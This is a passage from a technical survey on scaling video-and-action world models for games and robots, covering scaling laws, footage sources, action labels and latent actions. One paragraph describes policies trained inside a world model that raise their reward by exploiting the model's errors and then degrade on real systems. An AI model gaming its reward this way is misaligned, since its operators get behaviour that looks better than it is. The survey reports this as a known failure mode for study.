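# Scaling world models trained on video and action data: compute, data and what lower prediction loss means for control

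## What these world models are and what scaling them means

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next from its observations so far and its actions. The models covered here learn from video, such as a player's screen recorded with the controller inputs, a car's camera views with the steering, or a robot arm's camera views with the motor commands. Some video comes from cameras worn on people's heads, often with no record of the actions. Engineers want world models because a machine that can predict the results of its actions can compare several before choosing one.

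The largest of these networks now have billions of parameters. Anyone paying for a bigger one needs to know whether prediction error falls predictably as its builders add parameters, footage and computing power, and whether a robot, car or game-playing agent that relies on the model acts better when that error falls. A predictable fall in error does not by itself show that the agent will act better.

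The term "world model" has several meanings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply it to predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and networks that output video and actions together. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, define it more narrowly. They exclude a network that generates believable future video unless its predictions change with the robot's actions in a way that helps control the robot. The narrower definition is the one that matters for control, because a realistic video of a cup sliding left does not help a robot that has just pushed the cup to the right.

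### One recording, two prediction tasks

Write o for an observation (usually a camera frame), a for an action and t for the time step. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, define world modelling as learning the probability

P(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, …, oₜ₋ₖ, aₜ, …, aₜ₋ₖ)

where k is the number of earlier steps the network receives. Behaviour cloning is the neighbouring task, in which the network predicts the action that a demonstrator took:

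P(aₜ | oₜ, …, oₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋₁, …, aₜ₋ₖ₋₁)

Suppose a person steers a robot gripper by remote control and pushes a cup two centimetres to the right. The recording contains the frame before the push, the command, and the frame after it. A world model is given the first frame and the command, and has to predict the second frame, which shows the cup slightly further right, or on its side if the push landed too high. In behaviour cloning, a network trained on the same recording is given only the first frame and has to predict the operator's command.

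Behaviour cloning trains a policy, a network that chooses actions and can control the robot straight away. Zhu points to two weaknesses. The policy is trained to match the demonstrator, so nothing in the training objective pushes it to do better. And when the policy controls the robot, its small mistakes lead to situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger ones. A world model doesn't choose actions, so it needs a separate procedure that uses its predictions to choose them. But an engineer can use it to predict the results of pushes that nobody demonstrated, as accurately as the training data allow.

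World modelling also gets more training signal from each recorded step. A robot arm's action may consist of seven numbers, as Zhu observes, while a single frame can hold hundreds of thousands of pixel values to predict.

The two tasks are parts of one larger one. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of seeing a particular action together with a particular next frame splits in two ways:

P(action, next frame | history)
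= P(action | history) × P(next frame | history, action)
= P(next frame | history) × P(action | history, next frame)

The first line of the split is a policy times a world model. The second is a video predictor times an inverse dynamics model. The video predictor receives no information about the current action, and the inverse dynamics model infers that action from the frames before and after it. For example, it can infer the push from the cup's old and new positions. It can therefore add action labels to footage that lacks them. A world-action model is a single network that learns to predict both the future video and the actions that go with it.

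### Rollouts, open loop and closed loop

Moving a cup across a table takes many steps, so one predicted frame is rarely enough. In a rollout, the model repeatedly takes its last prediction and the next action as input to make a new prediction, so its errors are fed back in too. The survey *World Models* (2026) attributes the resulting damage to distribution shift, because the model more often has to predict from states unlike anything in its training data as the rollout gets longer. The result can be a future that is internally consistent but physically impossible.

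There are two ways to check a rollout. An open-loop test replays the actions from a recording through the model and compares the predicted frames with the recorded ones. In a closed-loop test, an agent uses the model to act, and its actions change what it observes next. If the model misjudges how far a cup slides by a centimetre, the open-loop score worsens only by the size of that error. In a closed-loop test, the same mistake may have no effect on the outcome, because the agent can see the cup's position in the next camera frame and correct its aim, or it may send the gripper into the cup and end the attempt.

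### Four uses in control

The most direct use is planning by search. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, built a family of robot world models at Meta that predict features, the numerical summary that a fixed image network computes from each frame, in place of pixels. An operator supplies one photograph of the finished task. The planner then looks for the sequence of H actions that minimises

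‖ẑₜ₊ₕ − z_goal‖₁

where ẑₜ₊ₕ stands for the features that the model predicts after the last action of the sequence, z_goal for the features of the photograph, and the bars for the sum of absolute differences. To find it, the planner samples many candidate sequences, rolls each one out in the model, keeps those that end closest to the goal and samples again around them. In the group's closed-loop simulation tests the robot carried out one action and then planned afresh from the new camera views. Search of this kind is slow: with the largest model, of 8 billion parameters, a multi-step plan took several seconds even with the work spread over multiple graphics processors.

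A team can also keep the network's weights and discard the search. It trains the network to predict video, then continues training it on demonstrations so that it outputs actions. The hope is that a network that can predict how a cup slides has already learned something about motion and contact that a policy needs. Hou and colleagues describe Cosmos Policy, which leaves a video model's architecture essentially unchanged and treats robot actions as extra frames in its sequence. They caution that nobody has settled whether video training gives a better start than training an equally large network on images and text. Some evidence suggests that the predictions matter less than what the network learned by making them. Zhu cites Fast-WAM, a world-action model that skips predicting future frames when it runs on the robot and still performs competitively with models that generate them.

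Training a policy inside the model is a third option. The policy picks an action, the world model returns the predicted observation, a separate scorer assigns a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase that reward. The policy can make thousands of attempts without using robot time or breaking anything, and it can end up better than the people who supplied the demonstrations. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the characteristic failure, in which behaviour improves inside the model but degrades on the real system because the policy has found errors in the model that raise its reward.

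Finally, engineers can evaluate finished policies inside the model, counting successes in simulated attempts to decide which policy to test on a real robot. For this use, the scores need to agree with those from hardware. Wang and colleagues warn that a model used to train a policy cannot also be used to certify it, because training has fitted the policy to the same model errors that the evaluation should catch.

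### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the resources spent on training it. Three quantities appear in it. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the amount of training data, which for most of these models means the number of tokens, the units into which frames and actions are cut before they enter the network. C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations. For the transformer networks in common use,

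C ≈ 6ND

because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the network makes its prediction and about four more when training adjusts the parameters. Video uses up tokens quickly. With the larger of the two tokenisers that Pearce and colleagues tested, one frame becomes 540 tokens and the accompanying action 16. A model of 100 million parameters trained on 10 billion such tokens would cost about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and get through roughly 18 million frames.

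The error in the formula is the prediction loss, and its unit depends on what the model predicts. Pearce and colleagues measure how improbable the model considered the correct tokens (the cross-entropy). Zholus and colleagues measure the absolute difference between predicted and actual features. No one can compare the two numbers directly. In either case the standard form is a power law with a constant added:

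L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first fraction shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the network and dataset become. Some of it comes from events that cannot be predicted from any history, such as which way an opponent in a game is about to turn. Researchers estimate A, B, α, β and E by fitting the formula to training runs.

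For a fixed budget C there is a best way to divide the operations. A network that is too small stops improving while there is still budget to spend, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has processed enough data. Researchers therefore train many sizes, plot the loss of each against the compute it has consumed, and trace the lower edge of the bundle of curves. This edge is the compute-optimal frontier, the lowest loss that any size reaches at each budget, and it often follows a power law of its own:

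L(C) = E + K/C^c

If c were 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the loss above E, and another tenfold increase would remove about a fifth of what remained. This regularity makes a scaling law useful because, as Zholus and colleagues argue, a team can forecast the return on another tenfold increase in compute before paying for it.

The best division follows from the two-part formula. At the optimum, moving a little compute from parameters to data, or back, gains nothing, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Combined with C = 6ND, this gives

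N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The two exponents add up to one, so whatever share of growth does not go to the network goes to the data.

Language models are the historical reference point for scaling. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recounts how Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that language-model loss falls as a power law, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude, and concluded that most additional compute should go into parameters. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, with both exponents near one half, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go to a network ten times larger trained on ten times the data. Later work traced most of the disagreement to differences in how the two groups counted parameters and compute and in their training algorithm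 settings, so a fitted exponent depends partly on how it is measured. Pearce and colleagues found a nearly even split between parameters and data for a world model of gameplay, but only with one of their tokenisers.

### Why the language-model recipe fits poorly

The recipe for dividing compute works if every token teaches the network about equally much, if a team pays for nothing except compute, and if a model becomes more useful whenever its loss falls. According to *Physical AI*, each of these assumptions is weaker for physical data.

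Consecutive frames of a cup on a table are almost identical, yet D counts each in full. Several cameras may also film the same event. The training set for RoboJEPA contains 15,022 hours of video but only 6,692 hours of robot activity. Much of a robot dataset therefore behaves like repeated data, and even in language modelling the benefit of repetition drops off quickly after about four passes. Pearce and colleagues used 8.6 years of human play in the video game *Bleeding Edge* and never trained on the same data point twice. Few robotics groups can do that, and Pearce and colleagues' own robot dataset covered 14 days.

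Collecting the data is the more practical obstacle. A team may be unable to get ten times the data, even if a scaling rule prescribes it. Every hour of robot demonstrations requires a robot, an operator and someone to put the objects back, and C = 6ND accounts for none of these. DROID, a widely used collection of robot-arm recordings, took 50 collectors at 13 institutions a year to produce and contains about 76,000 trajectories. *Physical AI* quotes an estimate by the roboticist Ken Goldberg that the largest remote-control datasets contain about a year of robot experience, while a person would need some 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a vision-language model. RoboJEPA's mixture pools 6,692 hours from 23 public datasets, which is about nine months of continuous operation.

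Researchers disagree about the assumption that lower prediction loss improves control. A world model's loss is averaged over everything in the frame. When a robot grasps a cup, the edge its gripper touches may fill a tiny part of the picture, so the model can lower its loss by rendering the tablecloth better without predicting the contact any better. Conversely, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model accurate only where the task requires it can support strong control. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) notes that the loss is also averaged over the recorded data, whereas success depends on the states the planner visits, and a planner searching through unusual actions may visit states that the recordings lack.

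This gap is called objective mismatch. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) credits Lambert and colleagues with showing in 2020 that a lower model loss can accompany worse control. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports an example from LunarLander, a simple simulated task of landing a spacecraft. As training went on, the world model's validation loss and multi-step prediction error kept improving, while the score of a planner using the same model could rise and then collapse.

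Pearce and colleagues defend using loss to measure model performance. Loss is available throughout training without extra work, while a reliable success rate takes many repeated trials. They argue that reports of a weak link between loss and performance came from small fixed datasets, where overfitting distorts the comparison, and that the link is strong when data are plentiful. Reanalysing an earlier study of Atari games and the dungeon game NetHack, they found correlations between loss and score stronger than −0.94 in every environment. However, those models were behaviour-cloning policies, so their loss measured error in predicting actions. For world models, they found a correlation of around 0.8 between loss and the quality of the generated video, but no agent acted on the predictions.

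Zholus and colleagues have since tested both prediction and control in one family of models, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. As compute grew, the error of nine-step rollouts fell along a smooth curve, and control improved with it on simple reaching movements. The relation was weak when the arm had to get around an obstacle, and a planner using a 300-million-parameter model earned a higher reward than one using a billion-parameter model. Larger models earned higher rewards on this task only after the group changed the last phase of training, replacing two-step rollouts with ten-step ones and adding higher-resolution images.

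## Choosing the footage: games, robots and human video

A world model can learn the consequences only of actions that its footage shows, so the choice of footage limits what the model can later do. Developers have used footage of games, robots and people, in very unequal amounts. Robotics groups work with thousands of hours, while collections of human video now reach a million hours. Gameplay is so plentiful online that one group discarded almost nine tenths of what it had gathered.

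### Gameplay

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained *Genie* on public videos of two-dimensional platform games. They first collected 55 million 16-second clips, about 244,000 hours, but many showed menu screens or the streamer's face. The team spent about ten hours rating 10,000 clips by hand, then trained a small classifier to separate the best from the worst and used it to cut the set to 30,000 hours. A 580-million-parameter model did better when trained on the smaller set. Its Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how far generated videos differ statistically from real ones, was 54.8, compared with 61.4 for the full set.

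Internet videos of games don't record which buttons the player pressed, so Genie uses latent actions, which are codes that a second network learns from the changes between frames. Genie has eight of these codes, and a player finds out what each one does by trying it.

In early 2024, Bruce and colleagues trained seven versions of the network that predicts the next frame's tokens, from 41 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The training loss (cross-entropy on video tokens) fell with every increase in size. They then trained a version with 10.1 billion parameters. The size comparison is now dated, and it never provided a useful scaling law. Every model processed the same 750 billion tokens, so the largest of the seven used about 34 times the compute of the smallest, and the results don't show how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data.

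A second project from 2024 got exact actions by recording an AI agent instead of human players. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play the 1993 shooter *DOOM*, and recorded its play from its first random attempts onwards. They used 70 million examples from these recordings to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator that produces a picture by removing noise in steps. The resulting model, GameNGen, responds to key presses at 20 frames per second on a single chip. They compared different dataset sizes but not different model sizes. A related model of *Counter-Strike*, which Valevski and colleagues mention, learned from only 95 hours of human play.

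Large amounts of human play with the controller inputs are harder to get, because someone with access to the game has to log them. Microsoft had that access through the studio Ninja Theory, which made the team combat game *Bleeding Edge*. Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues trained WHAM on recordings of 60,986 matches, as they describe in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (*Nature*, 2025). Microsoft calls the model Muse in its announcement, *Introducing Muse*. WHAM predicts both the next frame and the player's next input, so it is a world-action model. Kanervisto and colleagues give the dataset's size as over seven years of play and as roughly 1.4 billion frames at ten per second. Those figures don't quite agree, since the second works out to about four and a half years.

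The WHAM group trained models of 15 to 894 million parameters on play from a single map. They accurately predicted the largest model's final loss from the runs of up to 206 million parameters. Lower training loss also went with better video, with a correlation of 0.77 between loss and FVD on ten-second rollouts that followed the human players' recorded inputs. The main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, had an even better FVD, but not only because of its size. It also trained on seven maps and on higher-resolution images, which let its output match the real game more closely. This early work led to the larger scaling study of *Bleeding Edge* by Pearce and colleagues.

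The later Genie models are much more capable, but a scaling team can learn much less from them. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated three-dimensional worlds that accept keyboard and mouse input and stay consistent for up to a minute, though most of the examples last 10 to 20 seconds. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, August 2025) reported several minutes of consistency at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 720p. Neither announcement gives the hours of training video, the number of parameters or a comparison between model sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from data, size or design.

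Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it is the company's first real-time world model to generate its own sound, and that only selected testers can use it. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes photorealistic worlds that users start from text and images. Research models from 2026 are often much narrower. ReactiveGWM, described in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), simulates fighting games in which the user writes if-then rules for how the computer-controlled fighters react. Its developers trained separate models for *Street Fighter III* and the open-source game *Hikou no Mizu*.

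### Robots and people

Robot recordings include the commands that moved the robot, but the recordings are scarce. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) compares robotics with language modeling, where developers could draw on an estimated 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. Robotics has no comparable public stock of data, so most groups pool what others have released. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known pool, combines over a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot. RoboJEPA's training set is also a pool of this kind.

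Pooling also creates a problem, because robots with different joints and grippers need different commands. UniSim, an early case from 2023, avoided this by describing actions in language. According to Valevski and colleagues, it combined real and simulated videos to train a diffusion model that continues a clip from a written description of an action. "Push the cup to the right" fits a robot and a person equally well, but it doesn't specify how far to push, which a controller needs. When Bruce and colleagues trained a second Genie on robot video, they ignored the commands in some 130,000 demonstrations and 209,000 further episodes and had the model learn latent actions instead.

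Collections of human video are far larger. Ego4D, a first-person collection of daily activities, holds about 3,670 hours, and EgoScale, which concentrates on skilled use of the hands, holds 20,854. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) assembled a million hours by searching video platforms and the wider web, adding existing datasets and filming some new material. The collection mixes first-person and third-person footage, and its activity categories include the movements of game characters. It has no recorded actions, so software estimates the position of hands and bodies in three dimensions instead. A clip counts as ready for robots if the motion fits a standard humanoid skeleton to within 15 millimetres and over 60% of its frames are valid.

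Deng and Zhou tested the value of this footage using a thousandth of it. They started with a network trained on images and text, then trained it further on either 1,000 hours of first-person video from HumanNet or 100 hours of robot recordings. They turned each version into a robot policy with the same 34 hours of demonstrations. The version trained on human video matched the other and did slightly better on several of the five groups of held-out tasks. At that ratio, human video would be the cheaper choice wherever an hour of robot data costs more than ten times as much as an hour of human video. But Deng and Zhou measured validation loss and had no robot attempt the tasks. They also tested policies, so the ratio may not hold for a world model.

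The same experiment included a policy trained on 20,000 hours of robot data, and the human video narrowed the gap to that policy without closing it. The size of the remaining gap is hard to interpret because the footage wasn't the only difference. The 20,000-hour policy kept a trained module for producing actions, while the others started with an untrained one.

General video is the largest source of footage. NVIDIA's January 2025 technical report on its first Cosmos models describes about 20 million hours of raw video, including driving, hands at work, people moving and scenes from nature. NVIDIA cut this down to about 100 million clips for the main training, then adapted the models to particular robots with smaller sets of recordings that included actions. Later that year, Cosmos-Predict2.5 used 200 million clips.

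The table lists these systems by date. Training compute is in arithmetic operations where the builders gave a figure.

| System | Footage | Amount | Action labels | Parameters and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (February 2024) | Internet videos of platform games | 30,000 hours, filtered from 244,000 | None; 8 latent actions | 10.7 billion; 6.6 × 10²² for the 10.1-billion-parameter predictor |
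| GameNGen (August 2024) | An agent playing *DOOM* | 70 million examples | Recorded key presses | Stable Diffusion 1.4, retrained on 128 chips |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | "A large-scale video dataset" | Not in the announcement | Responds to keyboard and mouse | Not in the announcement |
| Cosmos, first models (January 2025) | General video | 20 million raw hours, cut to about 100 million clips | None in the main training | 4 to 14 billion |
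| WHAM / Muse (2025) | People playing *Bleeding Edge* | Over 7 years, or 1.4 billion frames | Recorded controller inputs | 1.6 billion; about 10²² |
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Responds to navigation controls and text | Not in the announcement |
| HumanNet (2026) | First- and third-person video of people | 1 million hours | Estimated hand and body positions | A dataset, not a model |
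| RoboJEPA (2026) | 23 public robot datasets | 6,692 hours of activity, 15,022 of video | Recorded robot actions | 22 million to 8 billion |

### What each kind of footage leaves out

The table shows that game datasets seldom offer both exact actions and unlimited volume, the two reasons people often give for using games. Genie had a large volume of footage with no recorded actions. WHAM had exact inputs, but from one game and only through an agreement with its studio, which stored a timecode with each frame to keep the images and inputs synchronized. An automatic player like GameNGen's can provide both, but its footage covers only the places that player goes. Valevski and colleagues report that GameNGen's agent never explored some parts of *DOOM*, and that the model makes mistakes there.

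Exact labels also don't guarantee that a model learns what the actions do. If a player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may make an enemy appear, because the agent in its training footage usually shot when enemies were present. The model has learned the agent's habit as if it were a rule of the game. The remedy is footage in which players do different things in the same situation, which is easier to collect in a game than on a robot.

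Programmers also invent a game's rules, such as how far a character jumps and whether a crate slides or breaks, and a world model trained on the game learns those rules. It may still learn a good deal that applies to the real world, for example that near objects hide far ones and that the view shifts when the camera turns. But seven years of *Bleeding Edge* gameplay contain no information about real friction, such as that between a china cup and a wooden table.

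A robot arm that pushes a real cup does record that friction, together with the exact command. Potter explains that remote-controlled demonstrations have the great advantage of matching what the robot can physically do. But they are expensive, and the operator often can't feel the object, which makes delicate handling clumsy. Potter also says that only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful for training.

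Human video has the variety that robot data lacks. It shows people cooking, repairing things and carrying shopping in settings that laboratories don't recreate. But human hands differ from robot grippers, so the recorded motion may be impossible for the robot. The estimated hand positions also contain errors, often when the held object hides the hand. Deng and Zhou accept that even a million hours of video do not close this gap between bodies, and they expect human video to supply a good starting point, not to replace robot data. They also warn that such a large dataset can seem universal when it may still favour certain countries, occupations and household routines.

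These gaps explain why the Cosmos models are trained first on a huge, varied collection of video without recorded actions, then on a small set with them. DreamDojo, a robot world model that starts from human video, follows a similar order.

### Unique and repeated footage

Hours are an awkward unit for comparing these collections. The usual scaling formula makes the comparison harder because it uses D for both the data a team owns and the data its model processes in training, which are equal only if the model trains on everything exactly once.

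Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate them. They write D for the unique examples and T for all the examples the model processes, counting repeats:

L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and E is again the irreducible loss, so the predicted loss lies between the two. h measures how far training falls short. Its first term shrinks as the network grows, and its second shrinks as training continues, even on repeated examples. The third term represents overfitting, where the network fits accidental details of its training set. This term grows with the size of the network and shrinks only when the team collects new data. Extra passes over the same footage don't change it.

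For a fixed collection there is therefore a best network size, however much compute the team can afford. With unlimited training the second term vanishes, and setting the derivative of the other two to zero gives

N* = (αa D^δ / γc)^(1/(α+γ))

Beyond N*, a larger network does worse. Bryant and Liu saw this directly with small networks that classify handwritten digits. With 60,000 different images, the best size was around 250,000 parameters. A team with a few hundred hours of robot video might in principle reach the same point and wrongly conclude that world models don't scale.

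The formula has good support outside video. Bryant and Liu fitted it to low-compute runs and used it to predict higher-compute ones in 18 tests covering images, a physics simulation and text. It beat every rival formula in 16 of them. One rival, by Muennighoff and colleagues, handles repetition by replacing D with an effective amount of data that levels off as passes accumulate. None of the tests involved a world model, so the fitted exponents should not be assumed to hold for one. The practical advice is easier to apply to world models. As new data becomes more expensive relative to compute, the best plan shifts towards collecting less data and making more passes over it, and robot data is among the most expensive to collect.

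The gameplay models differ in how often they repeated their training data, according to a rough count based on the published settings. Genie's final run processed about 1.02 billion frames from a filtered set of 1.09 billion, close to a single pass. The 1.6-billion-parameter WHAM processed about 0.9 billion frames from a set of about 1.1 billion. But the 894-million-parameter WHAM, whose loss researchers predicted from smaller runs, processed about 1.25 billion frames from a set of only 250 million. That is around five passes, slightly more than language models can make good use of. Because the researchers tracked training loss, which keeps falling when a network memorises its data, their successful prediction is weaker evidence about unseen play than it appears.

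To test the effect of unique data, Valevski and colleagues trained GameNGen's network on 1, 5, 10 and 70 million examples and measured how closely its predicted next frame matched unseen play. With the smaller sets, accuracy peaked earlier in training. With 70 million examples, it was still improving after 700,000 training steps, or about 1.3 passes through the data. In play, the model trained on a million examples could draw the game convincingly from new viewpoints, but its monsters could not be killed. With 10 million, detail and consistency improved. Learning appearance evidently takes fewer examples than learning rules, perhaps because every frame shows walls while few show a monster dying.

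Counting unique frames still overstates how much varied footage a dataset contains. Ninja Theory stored its recordings at 60 frames per second, and the WHAM group kept ten. Keeping all 60 would have given the dataset six times as many unique frames but no new gameplay. Scenes also repeat across recordings. The 34 hours of robot demonstrations in Deng and Zhou's experiment consist of 100 tasks with 20 episodes each. The twentieth attempt at a task adds something, because the gripper never lands in quite the same place twice, but it adds less than the first attempt at a new task. Deng and Zhou removed duplicate videos, which eliminates copies of a recording but not separate recordings of the same kitchen made on different days.

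The variety of situations in the footage, and of actions within each, matters more than the number of hours. Valevski and colleagues measured part of this effect by training one model on their agent's play and another on random key presses, then testing both on human play. When predicting only the next frame, the models scored 25.1 and 24.4 decibels respectively on peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better. After three seconds of rollout, the model trained on the agent's play led by 19.0 to 16.8, so measuring only one-step error would have missed most of the difference between the datasets. The lead was widest, at almost four decibels, in areas a moderate distance from the start, which a random player seldom reaches.

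Comparing losses can also lead a team to choose a worse dataset. *VidaForge* (2026) varied the coverage and quality of a training set and trained two video models from scratch on each version, one that generates video and one that predicts features. For both models, the version with broader coverage scored best on later benchmark tasks, but comparisons by loss favoured other versions. These were early training runs, and longer ones could change the ranking. The result need not conflict with Genie's gain from discarding most of its clips, because Bruce and colleagues were removing menus and faces, which don't show the effects of a player's actions. Neither experiment measured control, so a team with several candidate datasets would do better to train a small model on each and compare how well an agent acts using each model.

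## Choosing the action signal and the prediction target

Once a team has footage, it has to choose what the world model receives as the action and what it predicts. The form of the action limits how much footage the team can use, because most video has no recorded control commands. The prediction target determines what the loss measures, and therefore how useful a lower loss is for control.

### Recorded controls

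Robot logs usually store an angle for every joint, but the number of joints varies between arms. The Franka arm has seven and the WidowX has six. *CLAP* (Liu and Shorinwa, 2026) converts the logs into gripper poses. Seven numbers give the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open, and they mean much the same for every arm.

The numbers can be absolute (where the gripper should be) or relative (how far it should move), and findings conflict on which works better. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that relative joint poses improved NVIDIA's world model of the same name, because relative movements fall into a narrower range. Liu and Shorinwa found the opposite for gripper poses. On DROID recordings, their model reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 18.8 decibels with absolute poses and 16.8 with relative ones. They attribute the lower score to small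 errors that add up over a rollout. Both results may be right, because the set-ups differ considerably. Gao and colleagues tested a single humanoid and reset the reference pose every four time steps. Liu and Shorinwa pooled several arms, measured relative movement from the start of a window of past frames, and scaled each robot's absolute range to the same interval.

The timing of the actions had a larger effect than either choice in the DreamDojo tests. DreamDojo's tokeniser packs four frames into each unit the model predicts. When Gao and colleagues gave each unit only its own four actions, instead of the whole sequence, PSNR rose by 1.1 decibels on ordinary recordings and by 1.3 on unusual actions, such as reaching for an object and missing it. Switching to relative poses had added 0.3 decibels on ordinary recordings and less than 0.1 on unusual actions.

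Adding actions in an unsuitable form can make a model's predictions worse than leaving them out. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) reports a test that used a predictor's output to pick the true future out of many candidates. In a physics simulation, adding the actions improved the true future's average rank from 173 to 31. In PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, adding them worsened it from 180 to 350.

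### Labels for video without commands

An inverse dynamics model can fill in missing commands. A team trains it on recordings that contain both frames and commands, runs it over unlabelled video, and stores its outputs as pseudo-labels. The world model then receives these pseudo-labels as if they were recorded commands.

The method suits footage that resembles the labelled recordings. No gripper command describes a hand peeling an orange, so a network trained to output gripper commands cannot label that video correctly. Transfer is hard even between robots. Liu and Shorinwa trained inverse dynamics models to output learned codes from video, using one robot dataset at a time, and accuracy dropped sharply on other robots. Label errors also teach the world model false physics. If a hand pushing a cup moves two centimetres but the label records three, the model learns that the cup moves less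 than the hand.

For human video, software can estimate hand poses, as HumanNet does. Gao and colleagues chose not to use such estimates for DreamDojo. The estimates often fail when the camera moves and omit arm movements and walking, in addition to the familiar problems of hidden hands and differences between human and robot bodies. The group did test poses measured by gloves or a headset during filming, which indicates how useful much better estimates would be.

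### Latent actions and DreamDojo

DreamDojo's main training uses latent actions, which need no commands at all. A separate network of 700 million parameters learns them. Its encoder takes two consecutive frames, f and f′, and outputs a code z of 32 numbers. Its decoder receives only f and z and has to reconstruct f′. With squared error as the measure of reconstruction, training minimises

‖f′ − f̂(f, z)‖² + β · KL(q(z | f, f′) ‖ N(0, I))

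where f̂ is the reconstruction and q is the distribution from which the encoder draws z. The KL term is a penalty that grows as this distribution departs from standard random noise, and β is its weight, one millionth in DreamDojo. A frame at this network's resolution holds 230,400 colour values, far too many for 32 numbers to copy. The decoder can already take the cup and the table from f, so the best use of z is to describe what moved. This restriction is the information bottleneck.

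How tight to make the bottleneck is a matter of judgement. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to limit the information in the code, using general internet video: adding noise, as DreamDojo does; pushing most of the code's numbers towards zero; and allowing only a fixed list of codes, as Genie does. The fixed list worked poorly on varied footage, turning a man walking into a room into a blob. With the other two methods, looser bottlenecks gave lower prediction error as long as the encoder had access to the real future frame. But when a small network had to produce the codes from a robot's known actions, bottlenecks of intermediate tightness gave the most accurate rollouts.

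Gao and colleagues trained DreamDojo in two stages. They started with NVIDIA's video generator, Cosmos-Predict2.5, and trained versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters on 44,711 hours of first-person human video, 98% of it crowdsourced. This stage used latent actions as the action input. They then replaced the first layer of the module that processes actions with a new one for the target robot's commands, and continued training the whole network on that robot's recordings.

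To measure how much the latent actions helped, the group trained smaller models with this procedure and tested them on a humanoid handling objects absent from the robot's own training data. On a test modelled on EgoDex, a public set of headset recordings, PSNR was 19.95 dB without human video and 19.92 dB with human video but no action input. Adding latent actions to the human video raised it to 20.34 dB, and using the headset's hand poses instead raised it to 20.47 dB. The measured poses therefore improved PSNR by about half a decibel, and latent actions achieved about three quarters of that gain.

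Increasing the human video from 55 hours to the full mixture, with the same number of training steps, added even less, raising PSNR by 0.10 to 0.15 decibels on four test sets. The difference was clearer to human judges, who preferred the final 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo model to Cosmos-Predict2.5 trained without the human video in about 63% of comparisons, both for physical correctness and for following the actions.

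### CLAP's curriculum

Liu and Shorinwa, at Princeton, trained one video architecture with several kinds of action. Gripper poses are precise but exist only for labelled robot data. Language actions write the same coordinates as short text, which suits a pretrained text encoder but loses precision. Latent actions work on any video, but robots cannot use them as commands. Their training curriculum therefore starts with latent actions, including those from human video, then replaces the action module with one that takes gripper poses as input and trains on labelled robot data.

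On DROID, the curriculum reached 19.1 decibels, against 18.9 for latent actions, 18.8 for gripper poses and 17.2 for language. Ctrl-World, a model specialised for DROID, scored 18.9. On Bridge, a simpler set of robot recordings, latent actions beat the curriculum by half a decibel, and a specialised model beat both. The amount of training data also differed between the action types. Liu and Shorinwa chose not to equalise it because that would exclude the unlabelled video that latent actions are meant to use.

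The differences nearly disappeared after each version was trained further on DROID alone, with all four scoring between 19.3 and 19.5. At least by this measure, a team that plans to fine-tune on its own robot may therefore lose little by choosing the action type that lets it use the most footage. The choice matters more for a team that plans to use the model on a robot without further training.

CLAP has also guided a real robot arm. Two existing policies proposed actions, the world model predicted the outcomes, and a vision-language model picked the best. Over 20 trials, the success rate for picking up and placing a fish rose from 50% with either policy alone to 75%. This test used the latent-action version with a small adapter, so it doesn't show whether the curriculum improves control. Liu and Shorinwa say that differences between leading video models rarely show up on real robots.

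### Leaked futures and ignored actions

A latent action should describe the push, but the loss that trains it rewards any information that improves the reconstruction. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, study this in a linear model where the next observation is

o′ = o + q + ε

Here q is the change that the action causes and ε is every other change, such as a person walking past in the background. The decoder already has o, so it can get information about ε only through the latent action. The group proves that if ε varies in every direction, every code that minimises the reconstruction error contains some information about ε. The more of this information the code holds, the less capacity it has left for the action.

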